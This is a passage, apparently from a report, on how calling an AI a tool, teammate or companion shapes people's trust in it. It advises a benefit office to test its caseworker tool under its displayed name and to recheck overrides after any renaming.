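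No published experiment appears to compare human-in-the-loop, centaur and augmented intelligence. The nearest recent work compares other roles. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which shares its title with the Mayo Clinic survey, examines how people accept AI as a teammate, as support or as a tool, and notes that use of the word "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence about its effects. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people who picture AI as a "friend" or "assistant" tend to trust it more. This is only an association, and people may use the friendlier word because they already trust AI.

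These experiments add one modest requirement to the benefit office's list. The office should test the tool under the name that caseworkers will see in daily work, both on the screen and in the training materials. If the office later renames the tool, it should check a sample of overrides again, since caseworkers may accept more or fewer of the model's proposals even though the model hasn't changed.
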